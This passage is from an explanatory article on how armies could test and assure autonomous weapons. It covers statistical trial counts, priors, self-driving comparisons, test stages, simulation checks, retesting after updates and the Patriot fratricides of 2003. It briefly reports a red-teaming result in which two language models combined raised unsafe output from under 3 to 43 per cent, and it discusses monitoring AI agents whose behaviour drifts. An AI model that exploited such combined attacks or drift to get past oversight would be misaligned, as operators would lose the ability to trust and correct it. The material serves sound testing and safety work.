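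Different teams can make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others. Both programs are more likely to misclassify a bus in fog than a bus in sunshine, for example, so the army can't multiply their error rates and claim a combined rate of one in a million. Requiring the programs to agree still can't increase wrongful engagements and may reduce them, but it also lets more tanks through.

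In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would estimate a failure rate for the system more than 300 times too low. For the road vehicle, demonstrating that a pair of programs errs no more than once in a million encounters would take about three million error-free trials of the pair, the same number as for a single program.

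### Letting the design count

Engineers usually know something about a vehicle before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They express their beliefs about its error rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the test results.

The Beta distribution is convenient for error rates because each clean trial simply adds one to its second number. If the engineers start with a Beta(1, 200) prior, they have a Beta(1, 200 + n) distribution after n clean trials. The probability that the error rate is below one in 100 is then

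1 − 0.99²⁰⁰⁺ⁿ

This reaches 95 per cent when 200 + n is 299, so 99 trials are enough. The prior replaces 200 of the 299 trials, and at 40 trials a day the test takes three days instead of eight.

Before the first trial, the same formula already gives an 87 per cent probability that the vehicle meets the standard. Less obviously, the prior also implies a chance of only about one in 28,500 that the vehicle's error rate is above one in 20 encounters. Few engineers could honestly claim to be that certain about software that learned from pictures, even if they felt 87 per cent sure that it met the standard.

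If the assumptions behind the prior are wrong, the short test offers little protection. A vehicle that errs once in 50 encounters has about a 14 per cent chance of completing 99 trials without an error, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance of completing 299. An official can see how much depends on the prior by trying a weaker one, such as Beta(1, 50), which would raise the number of trials needed from 99 to 249.

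Littlewood and Strigini examined what could justify a strong prior for software. One possibility is the maker's record. If a company has used the same method on n earlier products and all of them met their requirement, someone who started with no opinion should put the next one's chance of doing the same at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 11/12, or about 92 per cent, which is useful but still leaves a one in 12 chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. A company that has built ten good missile-warning systems, for example, may have learned little about distinguishing tanks from buses. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing way to measure the resemblance.

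Mathematical proof can show more than trials can, but only in a narrow area. Engineers can prove that a program gives a certain output only if two parts of it agree. On the road vehicle, they might prove that the software never sends a firing command for a target outside the map boundary. But such a proof applies to a formal description of the vehicle and its surroundings, which does not include a compass that is ten degrees out. Engineers also cannot prove that the software recognises a bus, because nobody can write a formal description of "bus" that would allow such a proof.

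Design evidence therefore justifies a strong prior when the design physically limits what the gun can do, as a steel stop does, but a much weaker prior for the choice of target. It also justifies a stronger prior for the rule-based vehicle in the earlier comparison than for the trained one, but only for the rules that engineers wrote.

Part of the prior will always be someone's opinion. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider that expert judgement will inevitably remain important, and they want experts to treat their confidence in a claim formally. An engineer who supplied a Beta(1, 200) prior for the road vehicle should have to write down the reasons for it, so that someone outside the manufacturer can challenge them.

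The higher the reliability requirement, the more the case for meeting it depends on prior belief. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, an official wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand hours. He can reach that conclusion only if he more or less believed it before the test.

### What aircraft and cars have taught

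Engineers faced the problem of demonstrating very high reliability long before armies wanted autonomous weapons. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. That corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower requirement or give up on demonstrating it by experiment, and they disliked both options. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

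Their result has an exception that may apply to the road vehicle. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 36,000 chances to fail in an hour of flight. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing such a system to the same standard would take about 16 months instead of more than a million years, if each input can be run in a tenth of a second.

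The road vehicle has perhaps ten encounters a day, but a computer could replay a recorded encounter in seconds. At ten seconds each, 100 computers would get through three million replays in three and a half days. Finding three million recordings that differ enough to count separately would be hard, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each. Replays also leave out anything the cameras didn't record, including most of what an enemy might do.

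Self-driving cars are a closer comparison because they have to recognise buses, tractors and people in ordinary traffic. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule for clean records to American road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans. To show at 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this.

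That distance is the minimum, and it assumes the cars never kill anyone. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, about 5 billion miles would give an even chance of demonstrating it at the same confidence level. An 80 per cent chance would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. For cars only 5 per cent safer, Kalra and Paddock put the distance at 215 billion miles and called it "almost ludicrous".

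Ten years later, Waymo's robotaxis in American cities have come close to the smallest of these figures. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its count, the cars had about three crashes with serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. But Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

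Waymo chose the method behind these figures, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, looked at about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. In Austin the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than people, but they had driven few miles there. The institute could not make this comparison for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

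Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could drive the necessary distance before putting the cars on sale. Waymo built up its record by carrying passengers in one city after another, and learned about injuries much sooner than deaths because injuries are more common. When Kalra and Paddock's figures came out, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, had similarly proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which he estimated would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year.

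An army could copy part of this by parking armed vehicles beside ordinary roads with their guns locked and recording each time the software would have fired. Five hundred vehicles with ten encounters a day each would record 5,000 encounters daily without endangering anyone. Many of the same cars would pass every morning, so the design effect would make the effective sample a good deal smaller. Peacetime traffic includes no enemy tanks, but it is well suited to measuring how often the software would wrongly fire on civilian vehicles.

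They could also follow Bishop's suggestion and count milder events, such as the gun tracking a bus without firing at it. These would be more frequent and so easier to measure. But using them to predict attacks is riskier than using crashes to predict deaths. Bishop's argument relies on seat belts and air bags, which prevent most crashes from killing anyone whether a person or a computer is driving. A bus has no equivalent protection from a cannon, and a better tracking system could reduce the milder events without making the decision to fire any safer.

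### As good as a soldier

The best objection to requiring so many trials is that near perfection may be the wrong standard. Nobody requires a sentry to make only one mistake in a million encounters before he may carry a rifle. If the army would otherwise put a soldier beside the road, a vehicle that makes fewer mistakes than he does would save lives, so insisting on near perfection would lead to more deaths.

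Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this point for surgical robots, since surgeons make mistakes and a moderately dependable robot might often reduce the risk to the patient. They also noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. An army that insists on simple, well-proven designs may reduce the danger from its own equipment but become more vulnerable to the enemy.

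If the standard is to match human soldiers, the number of trials needed depends on how often soldiers make mistakes. If they wrongly attack one vehicle in 50, testers need 149 trials without a wrongful attack to show at 95 per cent confidence that a machine does better. They need 29,956 if the soldiers' rate is one in 10,000. Armies have very little idea what the rate is on wartime roads.

Most of what they do know concerns deaths. By the usual count, friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. That share could be high because soldiers made many mistakes or because the enemy killed few of them, so it doesn't show how often soldiers made mistakes per encounter. Calculating that rate would also require counting the times soldiers correctly held fire, but nobody files a report when, for example, a sentry lets a bus pass. Attacks on civilians are even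 harder to count because the soldiers may never learn who was in a vehicle they attacked.

Armies would be starting from much worse records than governments have for driving, where they have counted deaths and miles for decades. Even for driving, Kalra and Paddock warn against treating the human failure rate as known. One year's figure is only an estimate, and American road deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. Many crashes are also missing from the records. IIHS reports that around half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

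The army could measure soldiers' error rate directly by putting them through the same encounters as the vehicle. If the soldiers err once in 50 encounters and the vehicle once in 100, each side needs about 1,800 independent encounters for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference at 95 per cent confidence. If the human error rate were already known, the vehicle would need only about half as many. The soldiers would have to be tired and under pressure, because rested soldiers on a safe range would set too high a standard for the vehicle. The army would also have to decide which soldiers to test. If the alternative is a remotely controlled vehicle with the same cameras, its operator is a fairer comparison than a sentry with binoculars.

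Not everyone has accepted human performance as sufficient. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a study for the US Army, called for robots that follow or go ahead of soldiers to be more reliable in operation than crewed vehicles. This requirement concerned whether the robots would keep working in the field and avoid burdening the troops, not how they would choose targets. At the time, such robots could barely cross open country.

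For weapons, there are better reasons to require a lower error rate than a human's. A vehicle with the same error rate as a sentry does more harm if the army uses it in places where it would never have posted a sentry, because the number of encounters goes up. Vehicles are also more likely to all make the same mistake. A newly painted bus that fools all 500 vehicles would probably fool only a few of 500 sentries, because their eyesight, training and tempers differ.

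## Whether results from the test range hold in combat

A clean record of 2,995 encounters shows that a vehicle errs less than once in 1,000 encounters under the tested conditions. This result applies to combat only if those conditions represent it, and more trials of the same kind can't establish that they do.

A vehicle's error rate in service is an average of its error rates in different conditions, weighted by how often it meets each one:

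error rate in service = sum of (share of encounters in a condition × error rate in that condition)

Suppose the road vehicle wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in fog. It would perform very well on a dry test range. But if 5% of encounters on the road take place in fog, its error rate there is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0026. That is one error in 385 encounters, 26 times the rate on the range. Testers could correct for the difference in weather only if they had tried the vehicle in fog often enough to estimate its error rate in those conditions.

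### When battle differs from the test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. It did well with a sensor that looked for a single missile at an angle, but was right only about 25 per cent of the time with another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. As the title suggests, the program's confidence stayed at about 90 per cent, so making a gun hold fire when confidence was low would have helped little. Simpson blamed the training data. Both the angle and the number of missiles changed, so his account does not show which mattered more.

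Newer public figures are scarce, and the latest for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, date from 2024. It correctly identified 60 per cent of objects that year, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, War on the Rocks reported in 2026. New conditions can also cause problems for hardware. An officer in the Army's 10th Mountain Division said the Ghost X drone needs better power management in extreme cold, according to DroneXL (2025).

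Unlike the weather, an enemy can respond to a vehicle's weaknesses. An enemy who finds one will use it, creating more of the encounters in which the error rate is highest. A confusing shape that appears once in 10,000 encounters in peacetime could appear in every attack. Testers can include the disguises and decoys they think of, but the enemy will try others.

Ukraine's security service stopped using the American Altius attack drone in 2024 because Russian electronic warfare often cut its communications and kept it from hitting targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. The maker, Anduril, says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. It also told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but any hours flown without Russian jamming would not have revealed the problem.

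A software update can also make a good test record obsolete. The F-35 fighter has a pilot, but its software history illustrates the risk. Its developers planned to deliver new software every six months. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found in its 2020 report that changes often made the software unstable or disrupted other functions. Another DOT&E assessment found that later versions often caused problems in functions already in service. Testers stopped work on one version in February 2024 because it was unstable and had four deficiencies in the most serious category, according to Janes (2025). The next upgrade was "predominately unusable" during most of 2025, according to the DOT&E report quoted in Bloomberg's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026). A pilot notices when a display freezes, but if an update makes the road vehicle slightly worse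 at recognising buses, nobody may notice until it fires on one.

Machines can also fail when they operate together. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a rival company's boat rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, another drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and the boat makers declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source. If it is right, testing each product separately would have missed the fault.

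The crew is part of the system too, and it gets tired, so a good score on a morning's gunnery course is weak evidence of how the system will perform on the crew's third night without sleep. *Soldiers Stress Test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022) reports that after gunnery trials at Fort Carson, the Army concluded that two soldiers could shoot, move and communicate from a control vehicle, but that technology had to reduce their mental burden in long operations.

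### The sequence of tests

Armies try to find such problems in stages, starting with cheap tests of single parts and ending with field tests by soldiers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for testing AI as still emerging, but the stages are well established.

Component tests check one part at a time. Engineers might measure whether the road vehicle's recognition software classifies 50,000 stored pictures correctly, or how quickly the stop signal arrives. Faults are easy to trace at this stage, but parts that work well separately can still perform badly together. If a camera delivers its picture 0.3 seconds late, a perfectly accurate gun will aim three metres behind a tank crossing at ten metres per second.

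A simulation models the whole vehicle and its surroundings in software, so testers can run thousands of encounters, including some too dangerous to stage. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a neural network that points a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it away from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations before the satellite tried this in orbit. They insist on closed-loop tests, in which each action affects what the machine observes next. Tests on recorded data can show that software runs on a given processor, but not how its mistakes build up from one decision to the next. Even a closed-loop simulation lacks whatever its programmers did not know about or chose not to model.

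Engineers can fill some of these gaps by connecting real hardware to the simulation. Hobbs and colleagues ran ten tests with the satellite's processor and eight that added a copy of the board that controls its orientation. The processor tests revealed two faults that the simpler simulations had missed: the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and there was an error in how it calculated them. A similar rig for the road vehicle would reveal delays and bad connections, but its software would still be processing generated pictures, which would include conditions such as mud on the lens only if someone had added them.

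Range trials expose weapons to real weather, light and mud. When DARPA moved its dogfighting software from simulation to the X-62A, the team met no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. In April 2026 an AI agent steered the same aircraft towards an airborne target using live data from an infrared sensor, UK Defence Journal reports. Crashes are common at this stage. Anduril's Altius drone crashed twice in tests within a month, once after nosediving 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril calls such failures a natural and intentional part of testing, which is reasonable as long as the maker finds the cause and tells the buyer. Range trials are limited because staff choose what will happen, and they have only a few buses and tanks and a fixed timetable.

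Testers then fire real ammunition to see whether recoil shakes the camera out of line or smoke from the first shot hides the second target. They also measure how far shells stray, which determines how wide a margin the map limit needs. In the Pentagon's usage, live-fire testing includes shooting at the vehicle to find out what damage it survives. But testers don't put a bus full of people on a live-fire range, so a good result there is poor evidence that the vehicle would not fire at one.

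In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the vehicle in conditions as close to combat as is practical. The Army came close to such a test in a 2022 experiment in Texas, where cavalry soldiers spent several weeks in heat and dust with 12 robotic vehicles and six control vehicles, while soldiers from another regiment played the enemy. Major Cory Wallace, who worked on the requirements for the vehicles, said the aim was to expose the prototypes' weaknesses so the Army could fix them. Weeks in the field can reveal shortcuts and misunderstandings that engineers would never think of. But they provide few encounters of any one kind, and soldiers who know nobody will die may take risks they would avoid in a war.

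Opposing soldiers in an exercise are trying to win, so a separate team should try to make the software fail, and it should attack the complete system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with two language models that each produced unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. An attacker who used them together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. These were not military systems, but the lesson applies to a vehicle whose software, radio and map have each passed their own tests. Any weakness the team finds is real, but if it finds none, the army knows only that this team did not find one in the time it had.

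Monitoring after fielding is the only stage that takes place in real conditions. The army can record how often the vehicle fires, holds fire or asks for help, and investigate when the pattern changes. But the first sign of a fault may be that the vehicle has fired on a bus, and monitors can count only the errors that somebody recognises. In an Air Force experiment in 2025, AI planning tools made subtle mistakes, such as failing to account for which sensor suited the weather, according to Breaking Defense. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that AI tools outperformed human planners in a later experiment in the series. That will make it harder to find people who can spot the remaining mistakes.

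Software can do some of the monitoring. Hobbs and colleagues applied a monitoring program to data from the satellite's flight. The program's prediction of the network's performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The satellite missed the requirement because it had turned away to avoid the Sun, as it should have. The program had predicted a sensible compromise, which is easier than predicting an unfamiliar malfunction.

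### Checking the simulation

Most encounters in a test programme like this are simulated, so testers check the simulation's accuracy by comparing simulated events with real ones. After the satellite's flight, Hobbs and colleagues ran their simulations from its actual starting conditions and compared the results with the flight data. The simulated and actual orientations usually differed by less than five degrees, and the difference was largest just after big turns.

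That is good evidence that they had modelled the satellite's motion well, but weaker evidence that they could have forecast the flight, because a forecast would have needed starting conditions that nobody knows precisely days in advance. Physicists have excellent equations for a turning satellite. A road is harder to simulate because it also depends on what people do, such as what a farmer loads onto a trailer, and nobody has equations for that.

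A simulation should reproduce the vehicle's mistakes in the same encounters, as well as its overall error rate. Suppose that testers stage 200 encounters on the range, recreate each in simulation, and find that the vehicle makes ten mistakes in both. If only one encounter produces a mistake in both, the matching rates give little reason to trust the simulation, because two unrelated sets of ten mistakes would share half an encounter on average (200 × 0.05 × 0.05). The simulated vehicle is probably failing for different reasons than the real one. If eight of the ten coincided, the testers could use the simulation with some confidence to explore similar encounters that they had not staged. They should decide in advance how close a match they will accept, and withhold some of the range results from the people who adjust the simulation.

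Testers most want a simulation for conditions they cannot stage, but they have no real results from those conditions to check it against. For example, if a simulation closely matches trials held in summer, its results for snow are still unchecked.

Someone has to decide whether a simulation is good enough for a particular purpose, a decision the Pentagon calls accreditation. In September 2023, the F-35 programme certified its simulator as ready for operational testing with 65 known deficiencies, which it planned to correct before and during the next round of tests, according to DOT&E. The total doesn't show how serious the deficiencies were, because an unrealistic cloud and an unrealistic enemy missile might each count as one.

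### Counting the conditions

Makers of self-driving cars specify a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as types of road, weather and speed. They then measure how much of it their tests cover. A list for the road vehicle might have three levels of light, four kinds of weather, eight kinds of object, three distances, four angles and three densities of traffic, which makes 3,456 combinations. At 40 encounters a day, trying each once would take about 86 days. Running the 299 trials of each combination needed to show 99 per cent reliability in each would take about 71 years.

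Testers often save work by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Thirty-two well-chosen encounters can cover every pair on this list, such as a bus with fog or a tractor with dusk. This works well if faults arise from one or two conditions at a time, but it can miss a fault that needs three or more, such as an error that occurs only with a bus seen from the side at dusk in rain. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has confirmed that faults in AI agents (software that chooses its own steps towards a goal) arise from only one or two conditions.

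They also doubt that armies can describe a battlefield in advance as well as carmakers can describe a road. A test could cover all 3,456 combinations and still leave out the repainted bus, because nobody thought to include paint as a test condition.

### What to retest after an update

According to War on the Rocks, testing once and deploying forever is obsolete for generative models, which change constantly. Repeating all 2,995 range trials after each update would take an army 75 days each time, so its engineers have to work out which earlier results still apply to the updated model.

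When a part changes, engineers can go through the assurance case and mark everything that depends on it. A new radio affects the results on the timing of the stop signal but not those on recognising buses. A new processor may affect both, because the software could run at a different speed. Retraining the recognition software affects every trial in which the vehicle chose a target, even if the engineers added only a few pictures, because changing how the software handles tractors may also change how it handles buses.

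Replaying recorded encounters can save some of the work. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same recordings and count how often their decisions differ. The new version can make additional errors only where it decides differently, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of decisions that changed

Suppose the old version has shown an error rate below one in 1,000, and the two versions agree on 10,000 independent recordings. The share of changed decisions is then below about 3 in 10,000, and the new error rate is below 1.3 in 1,000. Each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the engineers can be at least 90 per cent confident in the new limit. Computers could run the comparison overnight. But each update adds another 0.3 in 1,000, so after ten updates the limit would be 4 in 1,000, with much less confidence behind it, and the vehicle would have to go back to the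 range from time to time.

The recordings must also resemble the traffic on the road. The method suits only a parked vehicle that classifies what passes, because if a new version drives to a different wood, no recording shows what its sensors would have detected there.

Some changes call for new tests even when the vehicle stays the same. The army may move it to another road, the enemy may bring a new kind of tank, or friendly troops may get radios that the vehicle does not recognise.

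### Machines that change without an update

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked which of the assumptions behind them hold for AI agents in military headquarters. These agents plan and advise, but an armed vehicle that planned its own ambushes would raise many of the same problems.

An agent that remembers past events can behave differently next month even if nobody changes its code. A rule that requires new tests after every update would not cover this change. An agent that had watched hundreds of harmless lorries go by might monitor lorries less closely. Engineers could prevent this by freezing its memory, but its users may want it because it learns about the road it watches. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it the same inputs as the one in service. If the two begin to make different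 decisions, the accumulated memory is a likely cause.

The comparison is difficult because an agent may produce different plans from identical inputs, and a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. Testers first have to measure this ordinary variation. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, in which seven had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. Testers also have to judge whether a change is for the worse, which is hard to tell from the order alone. An agent may give the same order to move a unit whether it is responding to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent.

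Nobody yet knows how much change should lead an army to retest a system, restore an earlier version or withdraw it, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. They also leave open how much of a commander's judgement engineers can turn into rules that software enforces, and whether testers can assess groups of agents that rearrange themselves. They see the largest gap in human supervision, where there are no agreed criteria for how much an operator must understand, how much time he needs to step in, or how much he can watch at once. Hobbs and colleagues also acknowledge that there are no established steps for verifying a spacecraft that keeps learning in orbit.

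Richard and colleagues inferred these difficulties from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, not from operational tests, and many of the remedies they discuss are unproven. They still argue persuasively for their main conclusion, that testers can support narrow claims about what a system will do in a stated role but not a broad claim that it is reliable.

### An assurance case for the road vehicle

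An assurance case for the road vehicle should therefore begin with a narrow top claim. The claim might be that, on this road in clear daylight between May and September, a trained crew can leave the vehicle in automatic mode, and it will stop at least nine in ten hostile tanks and make fewer than one wrongful engagement per 1,000 encounters. Three supporting claims follow from Tate's conditions for trustworthiness. The evidence below is invented.

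| Supporting claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops hostile tanks | It hit 22 of 22 moving targets in live fire, at the firing threshold it will use on the road | The targets did not hide, shoot back or arrive in groups |
| It leaves everything else alone | It made no mistakes in 2,995 different range encounters, or in a month beside the real road with its gun locked | There was no fog or snow, and no enemy crew surrendered |
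| Soldiers use it correctly | Operators stopped 45 of 50 staged errors in time | Each watch lasted only two hours, and testers chose errors that an operator could see |

The case must also include an argument that this evidence applies to the road. For civilian traffic, the argument is that during the month with the gun locked, the vehicle encountered the same kinds of buses and tractors it will encounter in service. For tanks, the argument depends on how closely the targets on the range resembled the enemy's tanks and tactics.

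The weakest part of the argument is the claim that operators would stop nine in ten of the software's errors, which would put the rate of wrongful engagements below one in 10,000 encounters. An operator may be at least as likely as a second program to repeat the software's errors, because a bus that looks like a tank in the thermal picture can fool both the operator and the software. An official should therefore give no credit for the stop button and work with a rate of one in 1,000. At 200 vehicles a day, the evidence would not rule out a wrongful engagement nearly every five days, so the vehicle should not be in automatic mode on the open road.

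The weapon could be in automatic mode while military police keep civilians off the road. If only two civilian vehicles a day get through, the limit falls to about one wrongful engagement in 500 days, without any more trials. When the road is open, a soldier should approve every shot and see the target for himself, perhaps through binoculars, instead of relying on the vehicle's camera.

Other limits follow from the gaps in the table. The crew takes the vehicle out of automatic mode at dusk and in fog or snow, and changes shifts every two hours. If a tank stops, the vehicle holds fire until a soldier has checked whether the tank's crew is surrendering. The approval lapses at the end of September, or sooner if engineers retrain the software or the enemy starts using different tanks. The enemy will soon learn these limits and wait for fog, when the vehicle does not fire by itself, so the commander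 has to keep enough soldiers with anti-tank missiles near the road to hold it without the vehicle.

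## What combat use has shown about reliability

The assurance case for the road vehicle does not count the operator's stop button as a safeguard. Experience with the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defense system, supports that caution. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, although their crews had the power to prevent or abort the shots.

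Patriot has a crew, but it can run largely by itself. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The batteries in Iraq and Kuwait were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

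### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by how they flew and by their failure to answer a coded radio challenge known as "identification friend or foe". Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought that narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have been better.

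The Tornado did not answer the challenge, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

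The crew had about a minute to decide according to the inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory. They followed their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

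US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry treated the transponder as one of several contributory factors. The British account is more useful for judging reliability, because repairing only the transponder would leave a weapon that might attack the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

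### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone had taken a second look and made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed on 2 April.

The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, explains that its radars could produce such false tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed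 its pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had again done as they were trained. The problem was that an order to prepare worked as permission to fire, which a test of the abort button would not have revealed. To find it, testers would have had to put a whole battalion through a false alarm under the new procedure, which commanders had introduced less than two weeks earlier.

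Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

### Two mistakes and three error rates

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight successes and one probable success.

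How bad the two mistakes look depends on what one divides them by:

| Two friendly aircraft shot down, out of | Error rate | Who would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US batteries | 18% | A commander deciding whether to let the system fire |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 | A pilot about to take off |
| 2 million sightings of friendly aircraft | 1 in 1 million | An engineer working on the software |

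The first figure is Hawley's. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three in 12, because it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. The number of sightings is only an illustration, but the Defense Science Board said that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

All three rates are compatible because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. With so few real targets, even rare errors can make up a large share of the attacks. Hawley traces part of the problem to the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaking a friend for an enemy was much less likely.

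The 18 per cent rate is also very uncertain. If the 11 engagements were independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 52 per cent.

### What testing had shown beforehand

Testers had already found the fault that killed the Tornado's crew. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that engineers didn't fully correct the problem and nobody taught Patriot crews about it. The coded challenge had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why this had never led to a robust fix. Pilots knew that Patriot radars often locked on to them, and they were afraid to fly nearby.

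Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He gave it to the head of the Army's inquiry 12 years later, and a technical specialist on the inquiry told Hawley he had predicted everything. The Army, however, had become complacent after the 1991 Gulf War because Patriot appeared to have succeeded against Iraqi missiles, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced its crews' experience and training.

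Testing was much less likely to reveal the false track that led to the F/A-18's destruction. According to the Pentagon test office's 2004 assessment, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the office had only one suitable simulator for the operational test before the war, so it could test only one battery at a time. A fault that arises between neighbouring radars would be unlikely to show up in such a test. Patriot testing missed this fault but found the other one years before it caused any deaths.

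### What the Army changed

The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission first. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war and that it was lucky no more missiles came. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

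The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the coded challenge and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. When the Army tested new software in 2006, Hawley's team found that friendly shootdowns and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent".

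Other fixes took longer. The first operational test to link two simulated batteries came in about 2010, according to DOT&E. In 2018, 15 years after the F/A-18 was lost, the Army was using a software version designed to reduce false tracks and improve identification.

### Drone boats and a fire

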